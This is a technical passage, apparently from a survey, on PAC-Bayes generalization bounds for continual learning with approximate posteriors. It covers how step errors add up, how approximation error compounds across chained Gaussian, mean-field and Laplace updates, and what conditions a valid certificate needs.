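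The developer can bound forgetting, rather than the current loss, by running the saved old posterior and the current one on the same held-out examples and comparing their losses. As in the recursive method, Hoeffding's penalty doubles for a difference between losses, to 0.17 for 200 examples. If the two models make mostly the same mistakes, the difference has a small variance, and an inequality that uses this variance is much tighter.

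If the results never influence training, the developer can test 100 successive models on the same held-out examples from one task by replacing δ with δ/100, which again raises the penalty to 0.14. But a developer who sees a poor result will probably change the training procedure, and the next model then depends on the held-out examples. If the developer learns only whether each of the 100 models passed or failed, there are at most 2¹⁰⁰ possible histories of results, and a bound that covers all of them has a penalty of 0.43 with 200 examples and 0.19 with 1,000. If the developer stops relying on the held-out set after three failures, only about 167,000 histories are possible, and the penalty with 200 examples is about 0.19.

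Once the learner trains on stored examples for replay, they can't also serve as an ordinary held-out test, so (10) no longer applies. A PAC-Bayes bound can still apply, but its prior must not depend on those examples, so the developer has to use a distribution from before the learner first trained on them. With 200 examples and a posterior whose divergence from that prior is only 18, the penalty in (1) is 0.27, about three times the penalty for a fresh held-out set of the same size.

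## Do the bounds still hold when the posteriors are approximate?

When a neural network is updated in a chain, each posterior is an approximation built on an earlier one. PAC-Bayes certificates remain valid, although their values may be worse.

Inequality (1) holds simultaneously for every distribution Q, including a poor approximation. *On the properties of variational approximations of Gibbs posteriors* (Alquier, Ridgway and Chopin, 2015) uses a theorem of this kind to bound the loss of both the Gibbs posterior and its variational approximation, changing only the distribution inserted into the bound.

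An approximate posterior can also serve as the prior for the next task. The proof of inequality (4) requires only that the earlier data determine P_t, and an approximation computed from those data meets this condition. The certificate stays valid even if an earlier update had a programming error, provided the developer measures the divergence from the distribution that the faulty code produced.

The bounds remain valid when the posteriors are approximate, meaning that they still hold with the stated probability. However, the approximation affects how tight they are, or how close they are to the true loss.

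### The cost of an approximate update

We can calculate how much tightness an approximation loses by comparing Q with the Gibbs posterior G for the same prior P, data and λ. Let Z be the average of exp(−λ × êr(h)) under P, so that G(h) = P(h) × exp(−λ × êr(h))/Z. Averaging log(Q(h)/G(h)) under Q gives

KL(Q||G) = KL(Q||P) + λ × êr(Q) + log Z.

Dividing by λ and rearranging, we get

êr(Q) + KL(Q||P)/λ = −(1/λ) log Z + KL(Q||G)/λ.  (11)

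The left-hand side is the part of Catoni's bound that depends on Q. On the right, the first term is its minimum, attained when Q equals G, and the second is the increase from using an approximation. Alquier and colleagues use this identity to show that variational inference, which picks the member of a family with the smallest KL(Q||G), also minimizes the bound over that family. The Laplace approximation and EWC use other criteria, so the same family may contain a distribution with a smaller bound than the one they choose.

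In a chain, the step error at task t is KL(Q_t||G_t), where G_t is the Gibbs update of the prior actually used, Q_{t−1}. Applying (11) to each task in inequality (5) gives

average er_t(Q_t) ≤ (1/(λT)) × Σ_t [ −log Z_t + KL(Q_t||G_t) ] + λ/(8m) + log(1/δ)/(λT).  (12)

The step errors therefore add up, and an error of a given size raises the bound by the same amount at task 100 as at task 1. Suppose that λ = 200 and each update has a step error of 3 nats (the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms). The bound on the average loss is then 3/200 = 0.015 higher than it would be if every update had been exact for the prior it started from.

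Developers can't usually compute Z_t or the step error, because both involve an average over all possible weights. They don't need to, because the training loss and KL(Q_t||Q_{t−1}) already account for the effect of the approximation. But if someone uses a formula for the ideal posterior's bound and deploys an approximation, the certificate leaves out KL(Q||G)/λ and may not be valid. One of Flynn and colleagues' bandit methods has this weakness.

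The step error also depends on the loss and the λ in the certificate. Nguyen and colleagues' variational method approximates a posterior based on the log-likelihood, with λ = m. Even if it matched that posterior exactly, the step error could be large when measured against the Gibbs posterior for the 0–1 loss at λ = 200. The certificate for the 0–1 loss would still be valid, but looser than necessary.

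### Comparison with a chain that was exact throughout

The figure of 0.015 comes from comparing each update with an exact update of the same approximate prior. If the learner had made exact updates from the first task, the later priors would have been different, and so would the minimum values −(1/λ) log Z_t.

Suppose predictors A and B have equal prior weight, and λ = 200. Their training losses are 0.05 and 0.10 on the first task, and 0.30 and 0.05 on the second. The exact update on the first task gives B a weight of about 0.000045. The table shows what happens on the second task if an approximation gives B a different weight.

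| Weight of B after task 1 | Step error on task 1 (nats) | Minimum of training loss + KL/λ on task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.065 |
| 0.000045 (exact) | 0 | 0.10 |
| exp(−30) | 0.00005 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0.00005 | 0.30 |

In the first row, the approximation adds 0.0015 to the objective on the first task but lowers the minimum on the second by 0.035, because it keeps more weight on the predictor needed for the second task. In the third row, the step error is negligible, but the minimum on the next task doubles. In the last row, B can never regain any weight. Variational inference tends to err as in the last two rows, since KL(Q||G) hardly changes when Q drops a predictor to which G gives little weight. Alquier and colleagues also note that variational approximations tend to be more concentrated than the Gibbs posterior.

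To see how this works over many tasks, take any fixed distribution ρ as a standard of comparison. By the definition of G_t,

−(1/λ) log Z_t = êr_t(ρ) + [ KL(ρ||P_t) − KL(ρ||G_t) ]/λ.  (13)

In an exact chain, each G_t is the next prior P_{t+1}. When we sum (13) over tasks, the divergences cancel except for the first and the last, and the last can only lower the total. So the average of training loss plus KL/λ along the chain is at most the average training loss of ρ plus KL(ρ||P_1)/(λT). If KL(ρ||P_1) is 1,000 nats and λ = 200, this second term is 0.05 after 100 tasks and 0.005 after 1,000.

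In an approximate chain, the next prior is Q_t instead of G_t, which adds a remainder of KL(ρ||Q_t) − KL(ρ||G_t) at each task. In the third row of the table, where ρ puts all its weight on B, the remainder is 30 − 10 = 20 nats. Dividing by λ gives 0.10, which is exactly the increase in the minimum. The step error doesn't bound this remainder because the step error is an average under Q_t, and B has very little probability under Q_t.

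### Guarantees that need exact posteriors

Haddouche and Guedj point out that an exact Gibbs chain ends at the same distribution as a single update on all the data, but an approximate chain generally doesn't. In the example, a single update on both tasks would give B exp(40) times as much weight as A, but the chain in the last row of the table ends with all its weight on A. A theorem about the posterior from a single update therefore doesn't apply to the distribution at the end of an approximate chain.

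Regret guarantees are also at risk. Regret is the learner's total loss, with each prediction made before the new data arrive, minus the total loss of the best fixed choice of weights. Chérief-Abdellatif, Alquier and Khan (2019), in *A Generalization Bound for Online Variational Inference*, restate a known result for exact Gibbs updating with a convex loss between 0 and 1. The learner predicts with the mean of its current distribution, and its total loss is at most

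total loss of ρ + λT/8 + KL(ρ||P_1)/λ

for any distribution ρ. With 10,000 steps, a divergence of 50 and λ = 0.2, the learner's average loss is within 0.05 of ρ's. This result needs no assumption about how the data arise, so an adversary can choose them. Its proof relies on the same kind of cancellation as above. Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues note that the terms no longer cancel when the learner uses an approximation, and that the accumulated error makes the bound "practically useless".

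Oracle bounds also depend on the posterior being exact. They compare the learner with the best available predictor, and their proofs use the fact that the Gibbs posterior minimizes the learner's objective. One of Friedman and Meir's oracle theorems on forgetting assumes that the learner computes the exact Gibbs posterior, and several others also require the earlier task's posterior to be a Gibbs posterior. A chain of Gaussian approximations to a neural network's posterior generally meets neither condition, although Friedman and Meir's data-dependent bound on forgetting still applies to it.

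Friedman and Meir's oracle result for cumulative loss bounds a Gibbs learner's average expected loss as both the number of tasks and the number of examples per task grow. It uses two predictors for each new task, the one with the lowest total expected loss on all earlier tasks and the one that was best on the previous task. The learner's average expected loss is at most the average, over tasks, of the lower of these two predictors' losses on the new task. If two tasks alternate, this bound is low when one predictor can do both but may be high when none can. When the tasks change slowly, the bound is proportional to the rate of change.

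We learn from this result which sequences are easy for an exact learner, but an approximate learner may not do as well on them. Friedman and Meir report that their oracle bounds are tight on linear regression. With a Gaussian prior and squared loss, the Gibbs posterior in linear regression is Gaussian, so a learner can compute it exactly. The Gibbs posterior for a neural network has no such closed form, so tight bounds on linear regression are weak evidence that the bounds are tight for neural networks.

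### Theorems for variational approximations

For a single update, Alquier and colleagues proved oracle bounds that cover variational approximations directly. When the loss is bounded, for example, the expected loss of the Gibbs posterior is at most the minimum over all distributions ρ of

er(ρ) + (2/λ) × [ f + KL(ρ||P) + log(2/δ) ],

where f depends on λ and the sample size, and equals λ²/(2m) in their classification results. For the variational approximation, the minimum runs only over the chosen family. The resulting increase in the bound is 2/λ times the smallest divergence between a member of the family and an idealised Gibbs posterior, which has λ/2 in place of λ and the expected loss in place of the training loss. If a Gaussian lies within 3 nats of this ideal and λ = 200, the increase is at most 0.03. The size of this divergence depends on the problem, so whether the approximation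 is harmless has to be proved case by case.

Alquier and colleagues did this for linear classifiers with a Gaussian prior. They approximated the posterior with Gaussians that had one width shared by all the weights, a separate width for each weight, or a full covariance matrix. They assumed that two classifiers with similar weights disagree on few inputs, and set λ = √(md) for d weights and m examples. Under these conditions, the exact Gibbs posterior and all three approximations satisfy the same bound. The gap between this bound and the best achievable loss shrinks roughly as √(d/m) × log m. If the constant in the assumption is 1 and there are ten weights, the gap is about 0.43 for 10,000 examples and about 0.06 for a million. The theorem therefore supports variational inference as a method but gives little assurance about a classifier trained on a modest sample.

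They proved a similar result for ranking, where the loss is the share of pairs that the model puts in the wrong order. A set of m items contains m(m − 1)/2 pairs, but the penalty depends on the number of items because pairs that share an item aren't independent.

Another theorem covers optimisation that stops early with the hinge loss, a convex substitute for the 0–1 loss. It adds a term proportional to 1/√(1 + k) after k steps of an optimal convex solver, so making the term ten times smaller takes about a hundred times as many steps. The 0–1 objective isn't convex, so there is no comparable guarantee on how close the optimiser has come to the best Gaussian.

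Their experiments show how much the choice of family can matter. The table gives error rates in percent on five of their seven datasets. The last column is for sequential Monte Carlo, a slower method that samples from the Gibbs posterior and serves as the reference.

| Dataset | Gaussian, separate widths | Gaussian, full covariance | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pima | 31.0 | 21.3 | 22.3 |
| Credit | 32.0 | 33.6 | 32.0 |
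| Glass | 34.6 | 19.6 | 23.3 |
| Indian | 48.0 | 25.5 | 26.2 |
| Breast | 35.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The full-covariance approximation matches or beats sampling on every dataset except Credit. The approximation with separate widths treats the weights as independent and does far worse on several datasets, either because the family is too small or because the optimiser found a poor solution. A PAC-Bayes bound would be valid for both Gaussians, but on the Indian dataset a valid bound for the first would probably need to be about 0.48 or higher. Continual-learning methods for neural networks often use separate widths because a full covariance matrix for a million weights has a trillion entries.

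For repeated updates, Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues replaced the cancellation argument with tools from convex optimisation. They analysed two algorithms that use a linear approximation of the loss. Sequential variational approximation (SVA) keeps a running total of the gradients and returns to the original prior at each step. Its regret bound has almost the same form as the one for exact updating, except that it compares SVA only with distributions in the chosen family. The proof assumes that the average loss is a convex function of the approximation's parameters and can't change too quickly with them, and that the divergence from the prior is strongly convex. Gaussian approximations meet these conditions if the loss is convex in the weights and the widths stay within suitable limits.

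Streaming variational Bayes (SVB) is chained updating, because it penalises divergence from the previous approximation. Its theorem applies only to Gaussians with a separate width for each weight, with means and widths restricted to a bounded region and with prescribed learning rates. The total regret is then at most DL√(2T), where D measures the size of the region and L is the most the average loss can change per unit of movement within it. If L = 1, each mean lies between −1 and 1, and each width is at most 1, the average regret after 10,000 steps is at most 0.10 for ten weights. For a million weights, the bound is about 32, which is useless for a loss between 0 and 1.

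The prescribed learning rates also defeat much of the purpose of a Bayesian update. In SVB, a weight normally moves in proportion to its variance, so weights that earlier data have determined precisely move little. The theorem divides the learning rate by this variance, which cancels the effect. For a given gradient, a well-determined weight then moves as far as an uncertain one, and the method is close to ordinary gradient descent.

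The convexity assumption excludes neural networks. Chérief-Abdellatif and colleagues tested one non-convex case, using a network with a single hidden layer to predict California house prices, and found that its average loss still approached the best loss possible in hindsight. Across their six datasets, the fastest method was natural-gradient variational inference, for which they had no theorem. They shuffled most or all of the data, so the experiments don't show how these methods behave when tasks change.

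Haddouche and Guedj's inequality (4) does not require convexity because it is weaker than a regret bound. It bounds the expected loss by the chain's training losses and divergences, which may be large. A regret bound guarantees in advance that the learner will do nearly as well as the best fixed weights, although those weights may perform poorly when tasks conflict.

### Conditions for a valid certificate

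A PAC-Bayes bound still holds when the posterior is approximate, but the certificate a developer computes may not match the theorem. The most common mismatch is that the bound covers networks drawn at random from the posterior Q, while people usually deploy the single network at Q's mean. For example, a model with one weight might be wrong whenever the weight lies between −0.1 and 0.1, and right otherwise. If Q is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, networks drawn from Q have an expected loss of 0.08, but the network at the mean is always wrong. For neural networks, the mean often does better than the random draws, but the bound doesn't prove this.

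The direct remedy is to deploy networks drawn at random from the posterior. A developer who wants one fixed network can draw it once and use a "disintegrated" bound, which holds with high probability over both the data and the draw. Haddouche and Guedj prove such bounds for chains. One simple form replaces the KL divergence with log(Q(h)/P(h)), where h is the drawn network. If Q and P are Gaussians of the same fixed width with a KL divergence of 5, this quantity has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of about 3.2 across draws from Q. The bound doesn't cover redrawing until a good network appears unless the failure probability accounts for all the draws.

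Sample compression gives a bound for a single network without any random draw. It applies when a fixed training procedure can rebuild the network from a small subset of the examples, so that the others act as test data. Allowing for every possible subset of 20 examples gives a penalty of about 0.22 with 1,000 examples in total and about 0.085 with 10,000. *Sample Compression for Self-Certified Continual Learning* (2025) uses this theory to build Continual Pick-to-Learn, which retains representative samples from each task and gives computable, non-vacuous bounds on the learned predictors after each task. A held-out test, as in inequality (10), also covers the mean network or any other network that doesn't depend on the held-out examples.

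The KL divergence may be infinite or impossible to compute. An ensemble of ten networks puts all its probability on ten points, so its divergence from a Gaussian prior is infinite. Dropout at test time, which randomly sets parts of a network to zero, has the same problem because a Gaussian assigns zero probability to weights that are exactly zero. As with EWC, the remedy is to add Gaussian noise to the weights, and the developer must then deploy the noisy version. A noisy ensemble is a mixture of Gaussians. Its divergence from the prior has no simple formula, but it is at most the average of its members' divergences. For ten members, this average overstates the true value by at most log 10, or 2.3 nats.

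If the mixture becomes the next prior, the new posterior's divergence from the mixture is at most 2.3 nats more than its divergence from any one member. Implicit posteriors, in which a second network turns random noise into weights, have no known density. Some methods train a classifier to estimate the divergence, but an estimate that is too low makes the certificate invalid. Adding Gaussian noise to the generated weights gives an upper limit on the divergence in the same way as for an ensemble.

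The developer must also estimate the average training loss under Q, because they can test only a finite number of draws. With 100 networks and an extra failure probability of 0.01, Hoeffding's inequality gives an error of up to 0.15, more than the whole certificate in the running example. A certificate for 100 tasks can pool the draws from all of them, which reduces the error to 0.015 with 100 networks per task. Drawing a new network for each of the 1,000 training examples in each task requires fewer evaluations and reduces the error to 0.005. If the developer reports only the average over a few draws, the certificate omits this error.

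Tuning λ on the data used in the certificate is another violation. The developer can avoid it by choosing λ from a list of values fixed in advance, as described for inequality (5). Haddouche and Guedj also mention a 2017 single-task bound by Thiemann and colleagues that holds for every λ at once. The restriction applies only to the certificate, so training can use any λ. Tuning the width of the prior on the current data creates the same problem and has the same remedy.

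Replayed examples can't count as new evidence if they have already shaped the prior. Suppose a spam filter has memorised 1,000 old e-mails and the developer uses them again as the sample for the next task. The filter makes no errors on them, so training leaves it unchanged, and with λ = 200 and δ = 0.05 the single-task bound is 0.04, whatever the true error rate. The developer can fix this by computing the training loss in the bound from new examples only, while still training the filter on the replayed ones.

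*Dynamic Feedback Engines* (Wu, Wang and Huang, 2025) gives an example where several of these conditions matter. Its method, GRACE, adjusts each layer's training according to how uncertain that layer's outputs are. The paper's PAC-Bayes theorem bounds the average loss of weights drawn from a distribution q_t, and requires a prior chosen before seeing the task's data. But GRACE trains a single set of weights and can be combined with replay. To obtain a certificate, a developer would have to define a distribution around the trained weights, compute its divergence from such a prior, and leave replayed examples out of the training loss.

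### A Laplace approximation as the next prior

*Learning Expressive Priors for Generalization and Uncertainty Estimation in Neural Networks* (Schnaus, Lee et al., 2023) computes PAC-Bayes bounds with an approximate posterior as the prior. It uses the Laplace approximation, which needs the curvature of the log-posterior for every pair of weights. A layer with 100 inputs and 50 outputs has 5,000 weights, so its curvature matrix has 25 million entries. Kronecker factorisation approximates this matrix by combining two smaller ones, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs, which together have only 12,500 entries.

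A second update adds the curvature from the new task to that of the prior, and the sum of two factorised matrices isn't itself factorised. Schnaus and colleagues use an iterative method to replace it with the nearest single factorised matrix. The full procedure therefore approximates the posterior with a Gaussian, ignores interactions between layers, factorises the curvature within each layer, and then factorises the sum. The result is still a Gaussian with a known density, so its divergence from the prior has an exact formula.

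In one experiment, the posterior of a small convolutional network trained on MNIST digits served as the prior for NotMNIST, a set of images of the letters A to J. This learned prior gave better bounds than a Gaussian centred at zero with equal widths. Tuning the curvature improved the bounds further, and additionally shifting the network's weights to reduce the bound brought it to 0.885. This bound is non-vacuous but guarantees very little, since random guessing among ten equally common letters has an error rate of 0.90.

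The objective that Schnaus and colleagues minimise isn't a certificate, because it includes an approximation that may be too high or too low. They first replace the error rate with the negative log-likelihood in bits, which is valid because it can only increase the value. A network that picks the wrong label gives the right one a probability of at most one half. They then approximate the average log-likelihood under the posterior with a second-order expansion around the trained weights, which saves them from going through the data at every optimisation step. A valid certificate requires going back to the training data and measuring the loss of networks drawn from the posterior. The developer can tune the posterior's curvature on the NotMNIST data, but must set the prior's curvature using MNIST alone.

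Schnaus and colleagues also tested their priors on a sequence of object-recognition tasks for robots, starting from a posterior learned on ImageNet. The average accuracy was 97.3%, compared with 96.0% for a prior with the same centre but equal widths. The standard deviations were 1.2 and 1.4 points, so the difference is modest. The system adds a new network for each task and always takes the main prior from the ImageNet posterior. Only the connections between networks use posteriors from earlier tasks as priors, so the experiment does not test a long chain of approximations.

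## How does approximation error build up over a sequence of updates?

In inequality (12), each step error adds to the certificate once, and the certificate stays valid however far the chain has drifted from the exact Bayesian posterior. The drift matters when someone uses the posterior for another purpose, such as judging how uncertain a reward model is about an output. The size of the drift depends on the later updates, some of which shrink earlier errors and some of which enlarge them.

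### Adding up errors in the log density

Let π_t be the exact Bayesian posterior after t tasks and Q_t the chain's approximation. As before, G_t is the exact update of the prior actually used. Here that prior is Q_{t−1}, so G_t is proportional to Q_{t−1} times the likelihood of task t's data. For each setting θ of the weights, let e_t(θ) = log(Q_t(θ)/G_t(θ)). The average of e_t under Q_t is the step error, KL(Q_t||G_t).

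Up to rescaling, Q_t is Q_{t−1} times the new likelihood times exp(e_t). If we apply this repeatedly back to the first task, Q_T becomes the original prior times all T likelihoods times the exponential of e_1 + … + e_T. The exact posterior π_T is the same product without the last factor, so

log(Q_T(θ)/π_T(θ)) = e_1(θ) + e_2(θ) + … + e_T(θ) + c,  (14)

where the constant c is the same for every θ.

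Suppose that every e_t lies between −η and η for all θ, so their sum lies between −Tη and Tη. Because the ratio Q_T/π_T averages 1 under π_T, c must lie in the same range, and the log ratio is at most 2Tη in absolute value. With η = 0.01 and 50 tasks, the approximate density is wrong by a factor of at most e, or about 2.7, at any θ. The bound 2Tη grows linearly with the number of tasks and doesn't depend on the data.

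Gaussian approximations rarely meet this condition, because the log ratio of two Gaussians with different variances is an unbounded quadratic function of θ. If G_t has mean 0 and variance 1, and Q_t has the same mean but variance 0.9, the step error is only 0.0027 nats, but e_t is 0.05 at the centre, −0.45 at three standard deviations and −5.5 at ten. The error is also unbounded when a Gaussian prior meets a logistic likelihood, as in a one-weight classifier. Far from the centre, the log-likelihood is almost linear, so G_t has the curvature of the prior there. A Gaussian that matches the extra curvature near the centre has it everywhere, so its error keeps growing in the tails.

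The final error can be large even when every step error is small. The step error averages e_t under Q_t, but KL(Q_T||π_T) averages the same e_t under Q_T, whose mass may have shifted to a region where e_t is large.

### A chain of one-dimensional Gaussians

The simplest chain has one unknown θ, a Gaussian prior and Gaussian noise. It is easiest to follow in terms of precision, which is 1 divided by the variance. If the prior has precision 1 and each task adds 1, the exact posterior after 50 tasks has precision 51, and its mean is the average of the prior mean and the 50 observations.

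An exact update with prior precision τ gives the old mean a weight of τ/(τ + 1), which is the ratio of the posterior variance to the prior variance. Any error in the old mean is multiplied by this ratio, which is 1/2 for the first task and 50/51 for the fiftieth. After 50 tasks, an error in the original prior mean has shrunk to 1/51 of its size, but an error made at task 40 has shrunk only to 80%.

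Late errors hardly shrink, so they can accumulate. If every update shifts the mean by the same amount in the same direction, the total shift after 50 tasks is 26 times a single shift. If the shifts have random signs, the typical total is about 4 times a single shift.

Errors in the variance can be worse, because they also change how much weight later data receive. If each update makes the variance 0.9 times what it should be, the precision follows τ_t = (τ_{t−1} + 1)/0.9, which gives τ_t = 11 × (1/0.9)^t − 10. After 50 tasks the precision is about 2,124 instead of 51, so the standard deviation is about 6.5 times too small. The fiftieth observation should have a weight of 1/51 in the mean but has only about 1/1,900. An error in the original prior mean never falls below an eleventh of its size, because later observations get too little weight to correct it.

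The table compares the total of the step errors with the final divergence from the exact posterior. In the first row, each shift is a tenth of the current standard deviation, and all shifts are in the same direction. In the last two rows, the final divergence includes only the error in the variance, and any error in the mean would add to it.

| Error made at each update | Sum of 50 step errors (nats) | KL(Q_50\|\|π_50) (nats) | Standard deviation relative to exact |
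|---|---|---|---|
| Mean shifted | 0.25 | 5.9 | 1.0 |
| Variance multiplied by 0.9 | 0.13 | 1.4 | 0.15 |
| Variance divided by 0.9 | 0.14 | 1.5 | 2.4 |

In the first row, the final mean is 3.4 standard deviations from where it should be, although no single update was noticeably wrong. The sum of the step errors is therefore a reasonable penalty to include in a certificate, but a poor estimate of how far the chain has drifted.

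The chain in the last row becomes too cautious. Its precision levels off at 9, so it can't become more certain than nine tasks' worth of data would justify. Variational inference tends to make the variance too small, but other approximations make it too large. Tegnér, Bloem-Reddy and Roberts (2018), in *Sequential sampling of Gaussian process latent variable models*, carry forward a Gaussian with the same mean and covariance as samples from the previous step, and limit how far back the model looks. They note that this reduces the effective sample size, so the approximate posterior is generally wider than the true one.

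### Lost correlations in linear regression

Shrinking the variance by a fixed factor at every update is a worst case for compounding error. Mean-field variational inference, which treats the weights as independent, also underestimates variances, but in linear regression with Gaussian noise this underestimation doesn't compound.

The exact posterior in this model is a Gaussian, and each task adds a matrix to its precision matrix. For a Gaussian target, the best mean-field approximation has the target's mean and the diagonal entries of the target's precision matrix. At each task, the chain therefore adds the diagonal of the new matrix and discards the off-diagonal entries. If the original prior has independent weights, the chain's precisions after any number of tasks equal the diagonal of the exact precision matrix, as they would in a single mean-field approximation to all the data. The resulting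 variances are too small because they exclude the uncertainty from not knowing the other weights, but chaining doesn't make them any smaller.

Repeated mean-field approximation makes the posterior means inaccurate. Suppose two weights have independent priors with mean 0 and precision 1. The first task measures their sum as 2, and the second measures the first weight alone as 2, each with precision 10. After the first task, the exact posterior has a mean of 0.95 for both weights and a strong negative correlation, because a higher value for one weight implies a lower value for the other. When the second task shows that the first weight is near 2, the exact update therefore lowers the mean of the second. The mean-field update leaves that mean at 0.95 because the earlier approximation discarded the correlation.

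| After both tasks | First weight | Second weight | Predicted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior mean | 1.83 | 0.15 | 1.98 |
| Mean-field chain | 1.45 | 0.95 | 2.40 |
| Exact standard deviation | 0.29 | 0.40 | – |
| Mean-field standard deviation | 0.22 | 0.30 | – |

The chain now predicts a sum of 2.40 for the first task, where the measured sum was 2, so it has partly forgotten that task. The second weight is off by 0.80, about 2.6 of the chain's standard deviations. A single mean-field approximation to both tasks would have given the exact means, so this error comes entirely from approximating after each task.

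### When an update enlarges an inherited error

In the Gaussian chain, the ratio of posterior to prior variance is always below 1, so an exact update always shrinks an inherited error in the mean. Stevenson, Bürkner and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Amortized Bayesian Inference with Reusable Local Posteriors*, analyse what happens more generally when a neural network performs the update. They split the error in the new mean into two parts:

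error = (network's mean − exact mean, both from the wrong prior) + (exact mean from the wrong prior − exact mean from the right prior).

The first part is the network's own error, and the second is the inherited error. For a Gaussian prior and any likelihood, a small error in the prior mean changes the exact posterior mean by that error times the ratio of posterior to prior variance. With several parameters, the ratio becomes the posterior covariance matrix times the inverse of the prior covariance matrix.

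When the likelihood isn't Gaussian, this ratio can exceed 1. Suppose the prior has mean 0 and variance 1, and the data equally support values of θ near 3 and near −3. The posterior has two peaks, near 1.5 and −1.5, and a variance of 2.75. If the prior mean is wrong by 0.1, probability shifts from one peak to the other, and the posterior mean is wrong by about 0.27. Posteriors with several peaks are common in neural networks because many settings of the weights are equivalent or nearly equivalent.

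Stevenson and colleagues studied a sampler rather than a sequence of tasks. It divides a model's parameters into blocks and repeatedly redraws each block given the current values of the others, using networks for the difficult blocks. They proved that if the sampler starts from the exact posterior, its divergence from that posterior after t sweeps is at most t times the networks' total error per sweep, averaged over the exact posterior. They also proved that a small average error doesn't guarantee that the sampler is accurate in the long run. In their counterexample, one parameter should take a certain value about 2% of the time. The network is wrong only when the parameter has this value, and the error makes the parameter likely to stay there. For one choice of constants, the average error is 0.08 nats, yet the parameter ends up taking this value 98% of the time.

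Their experiments were more reassuring. On a model of school achievement with 21,757 parameters, they trained a classifier to tell the sampler's draws from those of an exact method. The classifier was right 50.8% of the time, close to guessing, when given only the parameters shared by all schools and countries, and 76.4% of the time when given all the parameters. However, a sampler can revisit every block many times with the same data, which a chain of updates can't do once it has discarded its old data.

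Wang and Gorodetsky (2025), in *A Global Lipschitz Stability Perspective for Understanding Approximate Approaches*, bound the drift for almost any approximation method, including the case of a fixed unknown parameter. They measure errors by the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event. An exact update multiplies this distance by at most

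(highest likelihood of the new data at any θ) / (average likelihood of the new data under the prior).

The denominator is called the evidence. Wang and Gorodetsky apply the one-step bound at every task and add the new error each time. This bounds the final distance by a weighted sum of the step errors, with larger weights for earlier ones. The bound is finite if every step error is finite. *Bayesian inference via rejection filtering* (2015) similarly shows that small errors in the prior lead to only small errors in the posterior mean and covariance if the evidence is large enough.

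The factor is never less than 1, so the bound grows with every task. In the one-dimensional chain, the weight on an error made at task 1 is at least 5 by task 50, and for typical data it is about 200 billion. Since the total variation distance can't exceed 1, the bound is useful only if the early errors are extremely small.

Large factors can reflect real growth in the error as well as looseness in the proof. In the earlier example, where an approximation gave predictor B no weight, the total variation distance was only 0.000045 after the first task but rose to almost 1 after the second. An error matters most when it affects predictors that later data favor.

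Wang and Gorodetsky also give conditions under which an update reduces the distance. Roughly, the exact and approximate priors should agree where the new likelihood is high and differ mainly where it is low. They conclude that an approximation with a larger immediate error is sometimes better if it makes later updates more accurate. The approximation that kept 5% of its weight on B is an example.

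### Systems that forget their errors

Some chains of approximate updates can run indefinitely without drifting far from the exact distribution. Engineers use them to track systems that change at random, such as motorway traffic. In *Tractable Inference for Complex Stochastic Processes*, Boyen and Koller (1998) explain why the error doesn't keep growing. Their tracker keeps a distribution over the system's current state. At each step, it advances this distribution using the known transition probabilities, updates it on a new observation, and replaces the result with a simpler approximation.

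The random change makes errors fade. Take any two starting states and compare the distributions of the state that follows each. The mixing rate γ is the smallest overlap between two such distributions. Boyen and Koller proved that one random step reduces the KL divergence between the exact and approximate distributions to at most 1 − γ times its previous value. Updating on an observation doesn't increase the divergence on average. If each approximation adds at most ε to the divergence from the exact distribution, the expected total is at most

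ε + (1 − γ)ε + (1 − γ)²ε + … = ε/γ.

For a switch that flips with probability 0.1 at each step, γ is 0.2. With ε = 0.01, the expected divergence never exceeds 0.05. This bound holds on average over observations, so the error can be much larger after an unlikely sequence.

γ can be very small for large systems. Twenty independent switches of this kind have a joint γ of at most about 0.0001, which raises the limit from 0.05 to at least 95. Boyen and Koller recover the rate of 0.2 by requiring the approximation to treat the switches as independent. The rate falls again if the parts of a system influence one another, and it falls most when one part influences many others.

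A fixed parameter has no random change, so two different starting values stay different. Their overlap is therefore zero, which makes γ zero and the limit ε/γ infinite. Only the result about observations still applies, and it allows the expected divergence to grow to Tε after T tasks. Here ε is the increase in divergence from the exact posterior, not the step error, and it depends on the errors already present. In the chain with a shifted mean, the last update had a step error of 0.005 but added 0.34 to the divergence, because it moved the mean further in the direction of its existing error.

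Results for other tracking methods depend on the same mechanism. Chagneux, Gassiat and colleagues (2022), in *Amortized backward variational inference in nonlinear state-space models*, studied variational smoothing, which estimates each past state from the observations before and after it. They proved that the error for any one state stays bounded as the sequence grows, and that the error for a sum over all states grows at most linearly. Their proof requires the combined density of each change of state and the next observation to stay between two positive constants. The bound for a single state is loose, at 400 times the largest step error if the upper constant is ten times the lower one. Chagneux and colleagues call the density assumption "rather strong", and Wang and Gorodetsky point out that it fails when both the changes and the observations are Gaussian. It also fails for a fixed parameter,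 because such a parameter never moves from one value to another.

*Tweedie's Formula and Score-Driven Updating* (2026) gives a related condition for the mean of a Gaussian approximation. If exact updates multiply inherited errors by a factor that stays clearly below 1, the accumulated error is of the same order as the error from one update. Suppose θ in the one-dimensional chain drifts randomly between tasks, with variance 0.1 each time. The factor then settles at 0.73, and equal shifts in the same direction add up to at most 3.7 times a single shift. If θ is fixed, the factor approaches 1 as data accumulate, and the total keeps growing.

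*Goal-oriented inference of environment from redundant observations* (2023) discounts the old posterior at each update to remove accumulated approximation errors. If we multiply the old precision by 0.9 before each update in the one-dimensional chain, inherited errors eventually shrink by 10% per task. However, the data from old tasks lose influence at the same rate, and the precision never exceeds 10. Discounting is sensible if the tasks change, but the chain then no longer approximates the posterior that weights all tasks equally.

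### When data make the approximation better

When the parameter is fixed, errors may also be limited because the approximation itself improves as data accumulate. The posterior narrows, and a smooth log-likelihood is almost quadratic over a narrow range. A Gaussian approximation handles the quadratic part exactly. After t observations, the posterior's width is proportional to 1/√t, so the cubic part of a new observation's log-likelihood is proportional to t^(−3/2) across that width.

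If the shift in the mean starts at a tenth of a standard deviation and falls at this rate, the total after 50 tasks is 0.07 standard deviations, compared with 3.4 when the shift stays at a tenth. Manfred Opper found a similar result in his 1998 work on online learning, where he replaced the posterior with a Gaussian after every example. For smooth models that can represent the true process, the error eventually falls at the same rate as for the best methods that use all the data at once. This long-run result doesn't cover a chain that settles early on the wrong peak, or tasks that no single setting of the weights can fit.

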